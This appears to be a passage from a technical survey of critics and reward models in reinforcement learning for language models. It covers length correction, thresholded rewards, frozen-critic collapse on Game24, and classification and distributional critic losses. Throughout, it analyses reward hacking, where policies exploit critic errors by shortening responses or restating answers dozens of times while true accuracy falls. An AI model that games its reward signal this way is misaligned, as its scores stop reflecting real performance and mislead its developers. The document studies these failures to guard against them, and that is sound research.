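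A well-calibrated critic can show the same pattern. Suppose half of a policy's responses are short and 90% of them are correct, while the other half are long and 20% are correct. A critic that detects only length will predict 0.9 for short responses and 0.2 for long ones. Both predictions are right on average, yet a long correct response scores lower than a short wrong one. If the policy makes every response short but solves no more problems than before, the average score rises from 0.55 to 0.9 while the success rate stays at 55%. Short responses were more often correct in the training data, but the policy's shift to short responses broke that correlation.

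Something similar happened when Li and colleagues used the critic's raw score as the reward. Responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The critic's average score started 0.19 above the true success rate and rose to 0.70 above it. Accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points by step 100 and by 32 points by step 230. This is exploitation by the definition used here, because the critic's overestimate grew while true performance fell.

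That run used an earlier protocol, with a different policy and critic and a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 5,120. A run with the later policy and critic confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Responses became 35% shorter in 87 steps, and accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition peaked at 23.8% and ended at 17.1%.

### Correcting the score for length

Li and colleagues then tried to subtract the effect of length. They sorted responses from the starting policy into ten groups by length. For each group, they measured how far the average score of its correct responses was above or below the average for all correct responses, did the same for incorrect responses, and averaged the two differences. Subtracting this offset from each score removes much of the length trend and mostly preserves the gap between right and wrong answers, but ranking accuracy falls slightly, from an AUC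 of 0.959 to 0.941.

They trained four policies on continuous scores with different amounts of this correction. The strength in the table is the spread of the correction across responses to the same problem, as a percentage of the average score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The starting policy scored 21.2% on AIME 2026.

| Strength of correction | Steps | Peak AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy | Change in length | Responses at the token limit by the end |
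|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% | 5% |
| 16% | 141 | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% | 23% |
| 34% | 220 | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% | 26% |
| 56% | 257 | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% | 97% |

The strongest correction produced the highest peak of any run in the study, above the 25.0% peak of PPO trained on verifier rewards. This is thin evidence of how much a trained critic has learned, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign of that. Each evaluation consists of eight attempts at 30 problems, so the two peaks differ by ten correct answers out of 240, and each peak is the best of many noisy evaluations. After adjusting for that selection, Li and colleagues put the corrected run's peak at 25.7%, against 21.4 to 22.7% for the runs with a thresholded score. A variant that compared responses within a group instead of using the critic as a baseline also rose to 28.3% and then fell to 15.8%,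 which makes the rise and fall more credible than a single run would.

The correction itself rewarded longer responses. At full strength, it lowered the shortest responses' scores by 0.108 and raised the longest responses' scores by 0.129, a difference of 0.237. Two responses that the critic scored equally could therefore end up almost as far apart, because of length, as correct and incorrect responses to the same problem, whose scores differed by 0.256 on average.

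The policy used the extra length to repeat itself. The average response stated its answer 1.8 times at the start and 68 times at step 250, and 91% of responses never reached the end of their reasoning. The usual warning signs hardly changed. The critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout the run, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, was almost unchanged, and the critic's AUC was still 0.932 at step 250. The number of restatements tracked held-out accuracy far more closely, with a correlation of −0.87, and Li and colleagues suggest basing a stopping rule on it.

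This run is a mild case under the test for exploitation. Between the peak and step 250, the critic's average error on the training problems rose from −0.060 to +0.049, while accuracy on those problems did not improve. That error is small compared with the 13-point fall on AIME, so a developer who tracked only the gap between the critic's score and actual success would have missed most of the damage.

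### Thresholding the score

The version that Li and colleagues recommend turns the corrected score into a yes or a no:

reward = 1 if (critic's score − length offset) > 0.5215, and 0 otherwise

The cut-off was set on a sample of 512 responses so that the share passing it matched the share the verifier marked correct. The rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of those responses.

A threshold removes the incentive to raise scores that already pass. Raising a response's corrected score from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 0.15 to the continuous reward but nothing to the thresholded one, so a policy gains nothing by adding another restatement. But the threshold increases the reward for exploiting the critic's errors near the cut-off. If some habit of phrasing lifts a wrong answer across the cut-off, from 0.50 to 0.55, the continuous reward rises by 0.05 and the thresholded reward by 1.

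With a threshold of 0.6 and no length correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points, presumably because shortening still moved some wrong responses above the threshold. With both the threshold and the correction, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value in all three runs, which lasted 310 to 378 steps. The correction in these runs was 91%, stronger than in any of the continuous runs. Based on the pattern in the continuous runs, a correction this strong should have lengthened responses considerably, so the threshold probably kept the length stable.

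Errors at the threshold accumulated. The share of responses that earned the reward exceeded the true success rate by 0.5 to 1.0 points at the start and by 4.5 to 5.4 points by step 300. Over the same period, true success on the training problems rose only from about 52% to 53 or 54%, so most of the increase in reward was error. The stable runs therefore also exploited their critic, slowly and without visible harm. The critic's ranking of responses did not degrade, but the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect responses moved while the reward threshold stayed fixed.

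Using the verifier to reward a random half of the responses reduced the problem. The gap then ended at 1.3 points overall and 2.6 points on the half that the critic scored.

After 300 steps, the thresholded reward had roughly matched supervised PPO. One policy trained on the frozen critic averaged 41.1% across two years of AIME, the easier AMC competition and a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 41.8% for the policy trained on verifier rewards. The starting policy had already scored 40.0%, so supervised PPO improved it by only 1.8 points. With so small a gain, it is hard to tell whether the thresholded reward improves a policy as well as a verifier does or mostly leaves a good policy unchanged. Starting from a good policy also put less optimization pressure on the critic than training from scratch would have.

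### When the token limit changes

The critic was still usable as a reward when responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, which left about half of them unfinished. Li and colleagues refitted the correction and the cut-off, then compared one run using the critic with one run of supervised PPO under the same limit. Average validation accuracy was 47.6% with the critic and 46.6% with supervised PPO.

Training against the frozen critic failed with a limit of 1,024 tokens, within which only 0.7% of the starting policy's responses finished. Training on the raw score raised the success rate on training problems from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy on held-out problems, where the policy could write up to 12,288 tokens, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

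This failure differs from the collapse in length described above. Success under the training limit rose, and the critic's average score was about 0.4 too high from the first step. More likely, the critic was predicting the wrong quantity. A critic estimates the value of a policy that includes a token limit, and this critic had learned from responses with limits of 8,192 and 5,120 tokens. A promising first 1,024 tokens deserve a high score under those limits, but under the new limit they receive no reward unless they already contain the answer.

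Two measurements by Li and colleagues support this reading. They cut long responses off at 1,024 tokens and had the critic score the prefixes. Of the prefixes that scored above 0.5215, 88% came from responses that were correct when complete. When generation stopped at 1,024 tokens, only 21% of the responses that scored above 0.5215 were correct. A model that isn't given its token limit writes the same opening in both cases, so the difference comes from whether success is judged on the full response or on the first 1,024 tokens.

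The rise in training success suggests that the policy learned to commit to an answer early, which would lower its accuracy when it had enough tokens to reason. The critic could not have guided it much better at that length, since its within-problem AUC after 1,024 tokens was 0.60.

### Whether critics or updates cause instability

Li and colleagues also claim that the way PPO updates the policy causes the instability that many researchers blame on critics. They reviewed 74 of their own runs and counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy collapsed or grew far beyond its starting value. Of the 29 runs that made several updates from each batch of responses, 23 failed, compared with eight of the 45 that made a single update. Those eight all used batches of 256 or 512 responses, and none of the 25 single-update runs with batches of 1,024 failed.

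The pattern is strong, but the runs were not a controlled comparison. They differed in starting policy, token limit, clipping range and reward, and all the runs with the final, thresholded reward are in the group of 25. The stability criterion also leaves out accuracy, and the run that ended by restating its answer 68 times per response counts as stable.

The claim also does not account for the collapse that Yuan and colleagues traced to their critic. That collapse occurred at λ = 0.95, whereas Li and colleagues' recipe uses λ = 1.

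### A frozen critic on Game24

The Game24 experiment by Han and colleagues is the most complete failure of a frozen critic in this literature. Accuracy on held-out puzzles rose from 44.0% before reinforcement learning to a peak of 49.3%, then fell to 0.5% while the critic's score rose sharply. The matching run that refitted the critic ended at 57.5%.

Testing the critic beforehand would not have predicted this exploitation. On the starting policy's outputs, its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the outcomes. When eight attempts at a puzzle included both right and wrong answers, the attempt the critic scored highest was correct 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random pick. Han and colleagues report that training the critic on more data before freezing it did not help, and that the policy still learned to exploit it within a few hundred updates. They had trained the critic with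 cross-entropy on right and wrong outcomes, so a classification loss did not prevent exploitation here.

They also measured how far a policy can safely follow a critic without refitting it. They moved the starting policy in a single straight step along the critic's gradient. A step half the distance a policy normally moves in training raised Game24 accuracy by 4.4 points. A full-distance step changed it by −1.2 points (95% interval −3.7 to +1.3). On Countdown, a similar arithmetic puzzle, the full-distance step still raised accuracy by 3.9 points. The critic's gradient was useful near the text it had learned from, and how far it stayed useful depended on the task.

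The policy's direct access to the critic's gradient probably made the collapse worse than the one in mathematics. Its objective probably did too, because it was maximizing the log-odds of success, which have no upper limit. Moving a prediction from 95% to 99.99% adds 0.05 to the probability but 6.3 to the log-odds, so the policy could always improve its objective by raising a prediction that was already close to 100%.

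Maximizing the probability instead would weaken that incentive, much as a threshold does. Han and colleagues tried this only with a critic they kept refitting, where it lowered final accuracy by 6.1 points because the policy learned less from puzzles whose outcome was nearly decided. It is unknown whether it would have prevented the frozen run from failing. Their model also had only 105 million parameters, and all four tasks were synthetic puzzles.

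Refitting also helps when outputs are discrete. *Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one that keeps training alongside an ordinary language model. With the fixed model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52%. With the updated model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar tokens

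Refitting requires a steady supply of reliable outcomes, which developers who rely on human preferences do not have. They can try to keep the policy on familiar text instead. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, propose doing this through the critic. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, uses a model β of which tokens follow which prefixes in the reward model's training data. The critic's training target for writing token a after prefix s becomes

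- the usual target, if β(a | s) > 0
- the lowest possible value, otherwise

A token that never occurs in that position in the data therefore gets the lowest possible value, however highly the reward model would score the finished response. Tokens that do occur there keep their usual targets. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the policy stops using unsupported tokens and improves until it is the best policy that avoids them. To obtain β with little extra computation, they keep the reward model's original next-token output and train it on the same data as the score.

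The penalty reaches the policy through bootstrapping, which requires λ below 1 in standard GAE. An unsupported token lowers the critic's prediction for the next prefix, so the token gets a negative one-step error.

Dai and colleagues tested the method in the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, three smaller proxies and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Unsupported tokens became much more common under ordinary PPO as the gold score began to decline, but stayed rare under the new method, and the proxy and gold scores then rose together at all three proxy sizes. Most of the alternatives, including a penalty for drifting from the starting model, still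 led to over-optimization.

The method protects against a critic's errors on unfamiliar tokens, but not on familiar ones. Short solutions are common in mathematical training data, so the method would probably not have stopped Li and colleagues' policy from cutting its reasoning short. It also evaluates one token at a time. A response that states its answer 68 times is very unusual as a whole, but each token may be an ordinary continuation of the text before it.

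## Critics trained by classification

Refitting a critic and penalizing unfamiliar tokens both change the data a critic learns from. A simpler proposal is to keep the data and change the loss. A classification critic outputs probabilities over outcomes or ranges of value and is trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use to learn to predict the next token. The search or training algorithm still receives a single number, the mean of the predicted distribution.

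There are three arguments that a critic trained by classification resists exploitation: its outputs cannot leave a fixed range, its predictions are better calibrated, and it is easier to train and learns better features. Each has some support, but nearly all the evidence comes from text that nobody had optimized against the critic.

### Turning a return into a label

When the return G is either 0 or 1, the simplest classification critic outputs one number v, the probability of success, and its loss is binary cross-entropy:

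−G log v − (1 − G) log(1 − v)

The network usually computes v by passing an unrestricted number, the log-odds, through a sigmoid function.

Returns can also fall between 0 and 1, for example when the reward is a quality score or when the target includes the critic's own later predictions. The critic then divides the range of values into bins with centres z₁, z₂ and so on, and outputs a probability pᵢ for each bin. Its prediction is the mean, Σ pᵢzᵢ. Training needs a target probability qᵢ for every bin, and the loss is

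−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

Researchers use three main ways of turning a return y into target probabilities.

- A one-hot target puts all the probability in the bin whose centre is closest to y.
- A two-hot target splits the probability between the centres on either side of y, so that the mean is exactly y. The lower bin gets (zᵢ₊₁ − y) / (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) and the upper bin gets the rest.
- An HL-Gauss target places a Gaussian with standard deviation σ around y and gives each bin the area that falls inside it. For bins of width w, qᵢ = Φ((zᵢ + w/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((zᵢ − w/2 − y)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one.

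If y = 0.73 and the bins are 0.1 wide and centred on 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, the two-hot target gives the bin at 0.7 a probability of (0.8 − 0.73) / 0.1 = 0.7. For HL-Gauss with σ = 0.075, the same bin runs from 0.65 to 0.75, which is from 1.07 standard deviations below y to 0.27 above it, so its probability is 0.605 − 0.143 = 0.462.

| Target | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
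| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.008 | 0.135 | 0.462 | 0.340 | 0.053 | 0.002 | 0.73 |

HL-Gauss preserves the mean only if the whole Gaussian fits inside the bins. With these bins, a quarter of the Gaussian for a return of 1 would fall beyond the last edge at 1.05, and the rescaled target would have a mean of 0.96. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of PPO critics for language models, avoids this by running its bins from −0.1 to 1.1.

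### Where the losses come from

Imani and White (2018) introduced the histogram loss, whose main version is HL-Gauss, in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*. They studied ordinary regression, in which a network learns to predict a number from labelled examples and no policy is involved. The new loss improved accuracy, and they tested several explanations for the improvement. They found little support for reduced overfitting or better features, and concluded that the loss is easier to optimize because its gradients are better behaved.

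Imani and White's proof bounds the size of the gradient. For the histogram loss, the bound is proportional to Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|, which cannot exceed 2, whereas for squared error it is proportional to the prediction's distance from the target, which has no limit. The histogram loss therefore has a clear advantage when the targets are large numbers, such as game scores. The advantage is doubtful for language models with rewards of 0 or 1, because a prediction between 0 and 1 is never more than 1 away from its target. Imani and White argue that squared error can have much larger gradients even with normalized targets, but that requires predictions far outside the range. Six years later, in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) still wrote that the reasons for the gains were not fully known.

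In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) applied these losses to large value networks in reinforcement learning. Replacing squared error with HL-Gauss improved performance by about 30% on Atari games with mixture-of-experts networks, 40% on the word game Wordle and 67% on robotic manipulation. They attribute the gains mainly to better handling of targets that are noisy or that shift during training. Their formula for the two-hot weights is printed the wrong way round and would give the farther bin the larger share.

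Many of these experiments used Q-learning, which trains the critic towards

reward + γ × (highest predicted value among the next actions)

where γ is the discount factor. Taking the highest prediction is a form of selection, so the winner's curse operates inside training, and a critic with smaller errors should suffer less from it. The better scores are consistent with that. They are also what faster or more stable learning would produce, and a final game score can't separate the two. PPO's targets contain no such maximum, so any protection of this kind may not carry over to it.

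### The same ideal prediction

Let p be the probability of success from a prefix. The expected binary cross-entropy is

−p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v)

and its derivative with respect to v is (v − p) / (v(1 − v)), which is zero only at v = p. For the half-finished solution with a true value of 0.3, an output of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.611 and an output of 0.7 gives 0.950. Squared error also has its minimum at 0.3.

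Adding bins does not change this. If every return is 0 or 1, the critic is trained on only two targets, one for failure and one for success. Its ideal output is a mixture of them with weights 1 − p and p, which puts almost no probability in the middle bins. The mean of the mixture is p as long as the two targets have means of 0 and 1.

The losses do differ in how they weigh mistakes, which matters when a network cannot fit everything. Squared error penalizes predicting 0.95 when the true value is 0.1 about 72 times as heavily as predicting 0.6 when the true value is 0.5. For cross-entropy, the ratio is about 116. Training with cross-entropy therefore puts more pressure on a critic to remove extreme overestimates, which are the ones that selection finds. This is probably the best theoretical argument for classification, but it applies only to overestimates that occur in the training data.

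Neither loss constrains predictions for text outside the training data. Suppose the training data contain only responses that never restate their answer, which succeed 50% of the time, and responses that restate it once, which succeed 70% of the time. A critic that is linear in the number of restatements fits both groups exactly by predicting 0.5 + 0.2k for k restatements. A critic that is linear in log-odds also fits both exactly, by adding 0.847 to the log-odds for each restatement. Neither critic then has any avoidable loss on the training data. But if a policy writes a response with five restatements, whose true value is 0.2, the linear critic predicts 1.5 and the log-odds critic predicts 0.986.

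### What a bounded output limits

In this example, the bounded critic's error is 0.79 and the unbounded critic's is 1.3. The bound reduces the overestimate, but both critics rank the response with five restatements above everything in the training data, so best-of-n would return it with either critic.

An overestimate within the allowed range can also mislead PPO. In the two-token example, a prediction of 0.9 for a prefix worth 0.3 reversed the policy's preference at low λ. Bounding the probability also does not help if the optimizer uses the unbounded log-odds, as in Han and colleagues' Game24 experiment.

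Developers can also bound a critic trained with squared error, by clipping its output or applying a sigmoid to it. Researchers who attribute the bound to the classification loss would need one of these critics as a control.

A bound matters most when errors feed on themselves. In Q-learning, suppose the search for the best next action always finds one that the critic overrates by e more than it overrates a typical action. The inflated value enters the target, so typical actions become overrated by some amount b, where

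b = γ(b + e), which gives b = γe / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, b is 99 times e. If a critic has a fixed range, this process cannot raise its estimates above its top bin. A language model's critic trained at λ = 1 learns from actual outcomes, so it doesn't have this feedback loop.

### A search against both kinds of critic

The most direct comparison of the two losses under optimization comes from robotics. In *Policy Agnostic RL*, Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained critics on recorded robot data and used them to choose actions. In their main method, a pretrained policy proposes actions and the critic picks and refines the best ones. For comparison, they also used a stronger optimizer, the cross-entropy method, to search the whole range of actions. This method, which is unrelated to the cross-entropy loss, samples random actions, keeps the few that the critic scores highest,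 fits a Gaussian to them, samples again from that Gaussian and repeats.

They then compared the critic's predictions for the chosen actions with the returns those actions earned in simulated kitchen tasks, where a robot arm must complete four operations. At the start of online training, an HL-Gauss critic's predictions were far above the returns, and even above its own later predictions, when the robot had become much better at the task. A critic trained by regression overestimated the returns by much more. Its predictions became large positive numbers, although rewards in these tasks are never above zero.

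A cap on the output would be expected to have this effect, and Mark and colleagues explain the result that way. But the two measurements come from different tasks, and some of the difference may be due to the data. The HL-Gauss critic learned from a small dataset in which every recording shows the whole task being completed, while the regression critic learned from a dataset 37 times larger that mixes complete recordings with unrelated behaviour. Mark and colleagues also switched from squared error to HL-Gauss in any domain where a critic's values exploded in at least one training run, which supports the direction of the effect.

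The robot still failed with a bounded HL-Gauss critic. Before online training, it scored at or near zero in every task where the cross-entropy method chose its actions. When a pretrained policy proposed the actions instead, the robot scored 59 out of 100 on the task with complete recordings and 78 on the mixed one. The critic was therefore useful among familiar actions but still highly exploitable outside them.

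### PPO with an HL-Gauss critic

*Start Classifying* provides the most controlled comparison of critic losses in language models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and changed only the critic's output layer and loss between runs. Every critic trained for 30 steps before the policy began to change. The two-bin critic uses binary cross-entropy, and the other classification critics have 101 bins. DAPO, included for comparison, has no critic.

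The table shows averages over five competition benchmarks. Pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.62 | 40.74 |
| DAPO | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| PPO, squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| PPO, two-bin | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| PPO, one-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| PPO, two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
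| PPO, HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

HL-Gauss raised average accuracy by 2.86 points and pass@256 by 9.58 points over squared error. Classification alone does not account for the gain in accuracy, since the two-bin and one-hot critics both scored slightly below squared error. But all four classification critics beat squared error on pass@256, which is sensitive to hard problems. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% barely changes average accuracy but raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 23% to 72%.

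One-hot and two-hot targets give accuracies that differ by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the gain from HL-Gauss over squared error. This is suspicious because the targets are so similar. At λ = 1, every training target is 0 or 1. With 101 bins between −0.1 and 1.1, a return of 1 lies almost exactly on a bin centre, at 0.999. The two-hot target therefore puts 92% of its probability in the bin that the one-hot target uses and 8% in the next one, and the means of the two targets differ by only 0.001. Either a small amount of smoothing has a very large effect, or separate training runs differ by a few points by chance. The scores have no error bars, which would help to decide between these explanations.

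Accuracy also depended on the amount of smoothing. It averaged 18.74 with σ at 0.75 bin widths, 17.00 at 1 and 16.48 at 2, where the advantage over squared error was only 0.6 points. The researchers did not have to search these benchmarks to find the 0.75 setting, because it was already the default used by Farebrother and colleagues.

Further comparisons make it less likely that the whole gain was due to chance. HL-Gauss improved average accuracy from 15.33% to 17.18% on a different 4-billion-parameter model, from 44.91% to 47.13% when the model could use a search engine, and from 37.45% to 39.15% on mathematics with a code interpreter. An improvement seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

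None of these runs tested resistance to exploitation. The policy's advantages used λ = 1, so the critic was only a baseline, and its overrating a prefix could not lead the policy to favor that prefix, whichever loss the critic was trained with. The runs show that the loss can affect how well PPO trains. Testing exploitation in the same setup would require lowering λ, or freezing both critics and using them as the reward.

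### What the advantages show

*Start Classifying* attributes part of the gain to more symmetric advantages. At λ = 1, a success has an advantage of 1 − v and a failure has an advantage of −v. After 300 training steps, the researchers measured the average advantages on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, excluding problems that the policy always or never solved.

| Critic | Successes | Failures | Ratio of sizes |
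|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | +0.227 | −0.597 | 2.63 |
| HL-Gauss | +0.458 | −0.466 | 1.02 |

The asymmetry grew during training. Between steps 30 and 150, the ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.72 for squared error and from 0.34 to 0.85 for HL-Gauss.

A ratio of 1 is not the right target in general. Suppose a share p of the responses succeed and the critic is correct on average, so that its mean prediction is p. The advantages must then average zero, which requires

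(size of average failure advantage) / (size of average success advantage) = p / (1 − p)

A ratio of 1 is correct only if half of the responses succeed. A critic that predicts 0.5 for every prefix has a ratio of 1 but contains no information. The ratio of 2.63 would be correct if 72% of responses succeeded. The two policies solved about 35% of the whole competition. Leaving out some problems changes that figure, but the critic trained with squared error was very probably too optimistic.

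The same numbers show how well each critic separated successes from failures. The critic trained with squared error gave successes an average of 0.773 and failures 0.597, a difference of 0.176. The HL-Gauss critic's averages were 0.542 and 0.466, a difference of 0.076. If the two sets of responses were comparable, the HL-Gauss critic was less biased but separated the outcomes less. Removing the bias is useful for a baseline, but the larger separation might matter more for a search, which needs to tell good prefixes from bad ones.

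The researchers suggest that an optimistic critic gives rare successes on hard problems too little reinforcement. In a plain policy gradient, it cannot have this effect on average, because baseline errors cancel. An optimistic critic could still do harm by adding noise, or through clipping and repeated updates on the same batch.

### Calibration, and the text used to measure it

The researchers also compared the critics' predictions with true values for 7,680 prefixes, four from each of 64 responses to each of 30 AIME problems. They estimated each true value from 256 continuations. HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, by 19.4%. It also lowered the expected calibration error, which groups prefixes by prediction and averages the gap between predicted and observed success rates, by 18.4%. The improvement was largest for prefixes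 with a true value below one half, where optimism is most harmful.

The HL-Gauss critic was still poorly calibrated. Its predictions differed from the observed success rate by about 21 percentage points on average (expected calibration error 0.213).

More importantly, these were ordinary samples from a policy, and a critic with a smaller average error on such samples can be worse for selection. For example, one critic might be wrong by 0.1, up or down, on every response, while a second is exact except on one response in 1,000, which it overrates by 0.9 and scores above all the rest. The second critic's mean squared error is about 12 times smaller. But best-of-1,000 with the first critic never returns a response more than 0.2 worse than the best available, whereas with the second it returns an overrated response 63% of the time.

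*Start Classifying* also groups the prefixes by true value. The critic trained with squared error overrates prefixes that usually fail and underrates those that usually succeed, while the average error of the HL-Gauss critic is close to zero in every group. An average error near zero does not protect against overestimates. In the Gaussian model of best-of-n, the critic's errors were assumed to average zero at every true value, and half of the winner's apparent advantage was still error. A critic that predicts the overall success rate for every prefix overrates the bad ones and underrates the good ones, but a search can't exploit these errors because every prefix gets the same score.

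A more relevant measurement would compare the two critics' errors on text chosen by best-of-n or beam search as n grows. The continuations this requires are no harder to sample than those the researchers already used.

### Better features and unfamiliar text

In its simple version, the claim about features is that more outputs give the network more to learn from. A critic with one output passes a gradient back to the network's last layer in only one direction for each example, because the error multiplies a single weight vector. With 101 outputs, the gradient can combine 101 such vectors. However, the one-hot critic also has 101 outputs, and it did worse than the critic trained with squared error. *Start Classifying* therefore points to the smoothing, which discourages the network from pushing its probabilities to 0 or 1, as a plausible mechanism rather than a full explanation.

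Even if classification produces better features, the improvement is specific to the kind of data used in training. Imani and White showed improved accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. A policy under optimization writes a different kind of text, and it may learn to imitate the features that predict success in ordinary solutions. For example, a feature that detects confident, well-organized reasoning would lower the loss on ordinary text but still lead the critic to overrate a mistake presented in that style.

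### Search guided by a classification critic

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification critic to guide search on a large scale. DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters generated openings of responses to about 45,000 mathematical problems, and the smallest model then completed each opening from four random points, producing 2.5 million labelled continuations. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic was trained to classify these as correct, incorrect or incomplete (cut off by the token limit). The critic's value for a prefix is the probability it assigns to "correct".

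The search worked in blocks of 4,096 tokens. After each block it kept half of the candidates and continued each survivor in two ways. At the end, the responses voted on the answer, with the critic's scores as weights. The table gives average accuracy on four competitions when the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a budget of 256 responses. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for the best result as 64, but its results table gives 256.)

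| Scorer | Weighted vote without search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Classification critic, 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Reward model trained on pairs, 1.5B | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 process reward model, 7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |

An unweighted vote reached 39.7%. Choosing blocks at random during the search, with everything else the same, gave lower accuracy, so the critic's choices were better than chance. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy rose with the budget, with no sign of a plateau, when the critic guided 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

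The rise is weaker evidence of resistance to exploitation than it appears, because the extra budget added parallel searches and enlarged the vote without making each search optimize harder. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, which allowed at most four rounds per search. Each round discards half of the candidates and so can at most double the probability of a continuation. At any budget, a search can therefore raise that probability by at most a factor of 16.

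Results were worse when the critic had more influence on the output. Accuracy fell with shorter blocks, which require more rounds of selection. Keeping half of the candidates worked better than keeping a smaller share. When the critic picked the final answer by best-of-n instead of a vote, the search did no better than sampling complete responses. Critic errors would explain all three results, though less variety among the surviving responses could explain the first two.

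The advantage over an unweighted vote was 6.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 5.9 for the 7-billion one and 1.4 for the 14-billion one. On the 2025 AIME, search with the largest model scored 59.6%, compared with 67.0% for a plain vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning is unfamiliar to the critic. Unfamiliarity can be only part of the reason, since the 14-billion-parameter model wrote some of the openings in the training data. The critic was also trained to predict how often the smallest model would finish correctly, which is the wrong target for a stronger model that may easily finish a prefix the smallest cannot. The budgets also differed, from 256 responses for the smallest model to 64 for the largest.

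Wang and colleagues state that cross-entropy leads to better decisions than squared error, but they cite earlier work for this and did not train a squared-error critic themselves. Their closest control is the reward model trained on about 122,000 pairs of finished responses instead of 2.5 million continuations, so the difference in data may explain its lower accuracy.

It would be just as unsafe to compare the success of Wang and colleagues' critic, trained by classification, with the losses that Yu and colleagues found when searching with a critic trained by squared error. Yu and colleagues' search selected more harshly and more often, and they measured coverage instead of the accuracy of a vote. Wang and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could train a second critic on the same continuations with squared error and run both critics through the same search, making the blocks shorter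 and the selection harsher until one critic fails.

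## Distributional critics

An HL-Gauss critic outputs probabilities over bins of possible returns, but PPO uses only their mean. The Gaussian in each training target also adds spread that the returns do not have, so the probabilities do not accurately describe the distribution of returns. *Start Classifying* accordingly treats the bins as a way to train an ordinary scalar critic. A distributional critic is trained to predict the distribution of returns, so a search or a policy could use statistics other than the mean.

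A distributional critic learns the spread of outcomes, rather than its own uncertainty about unfamiliar text. It may therefore fail at its intended use, which is to predict a wide spread for such text so that a cautious search avoids it. When rewards are 0 or 1, the spread adds no information beyond the mean.

### Quantile regression

A quantile critic describes the distribution with a list of values, one for each of several levels τ between 0 and 1. The return is at or below the τ-quantile with probability τ, so the 0.1-quantile is a bad outcome and the 0.5-quantile is the median. For a prediction θ and an observed return y, the loss is

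- τ (y − θ) if y ≥ θ
- (1 − τ)(θ − y) if y < θ

At τ = 0.1, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. If F(θ) is the fraction of returns below the prediction θ, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to θ is F(θ) − τ. The expected loss is therefore lowest when a fraction τ of the returns is below θ.

Suppose a model is writing a program, and the reward is the share of unit tests the finished program passes. An experimenter completes each of two partial programs ten times.

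| Partial program | Returns of ten completions | Mean | 0.1-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 three times, 0.6 four times, 0.7 three times | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 twice, 0.8 four times, 0.9 four times | 0.70 | 0.1 |

For program B at τ = 0.1, predicting 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.06, while predicting the mean of 0.7 gives 0.12. The critic is accurate about both programs, but a search that uses the mean keeps B, while one that uses the 0.1-quantile keeps A. Using the quantile lowers the average reward by 0.1 but avoids a one-in-five chance of a nearly useless program.

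Many implementations use a quantile Huber loss, which squares errors smaller than a threshold. This can distort the mean when rewards are 0 or 1. With a threshold of 1, a common choice, every error is squared. The best prediction at level τ for a prefix with success probability p is then pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)(1 − τ)), which is not a quantile. Across all levels, these predictions average 0.18 for a prefix with a true value of 0.1, and 0.82 for one with a true value of 0.9.

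### Chance in the outcome and ignorance in the critic

When a return is either 0 or 1, its mean is the success probability p, which determines the entire distribution, including the variance p(1 − p). If a critic predicts a mean of 0.95 for an unfamiliar prefix with a true value of 0.1, it also predicts a variance of 0.0475, about half the true variance of 0.09, so the prefix looks both better and less risky than it is.

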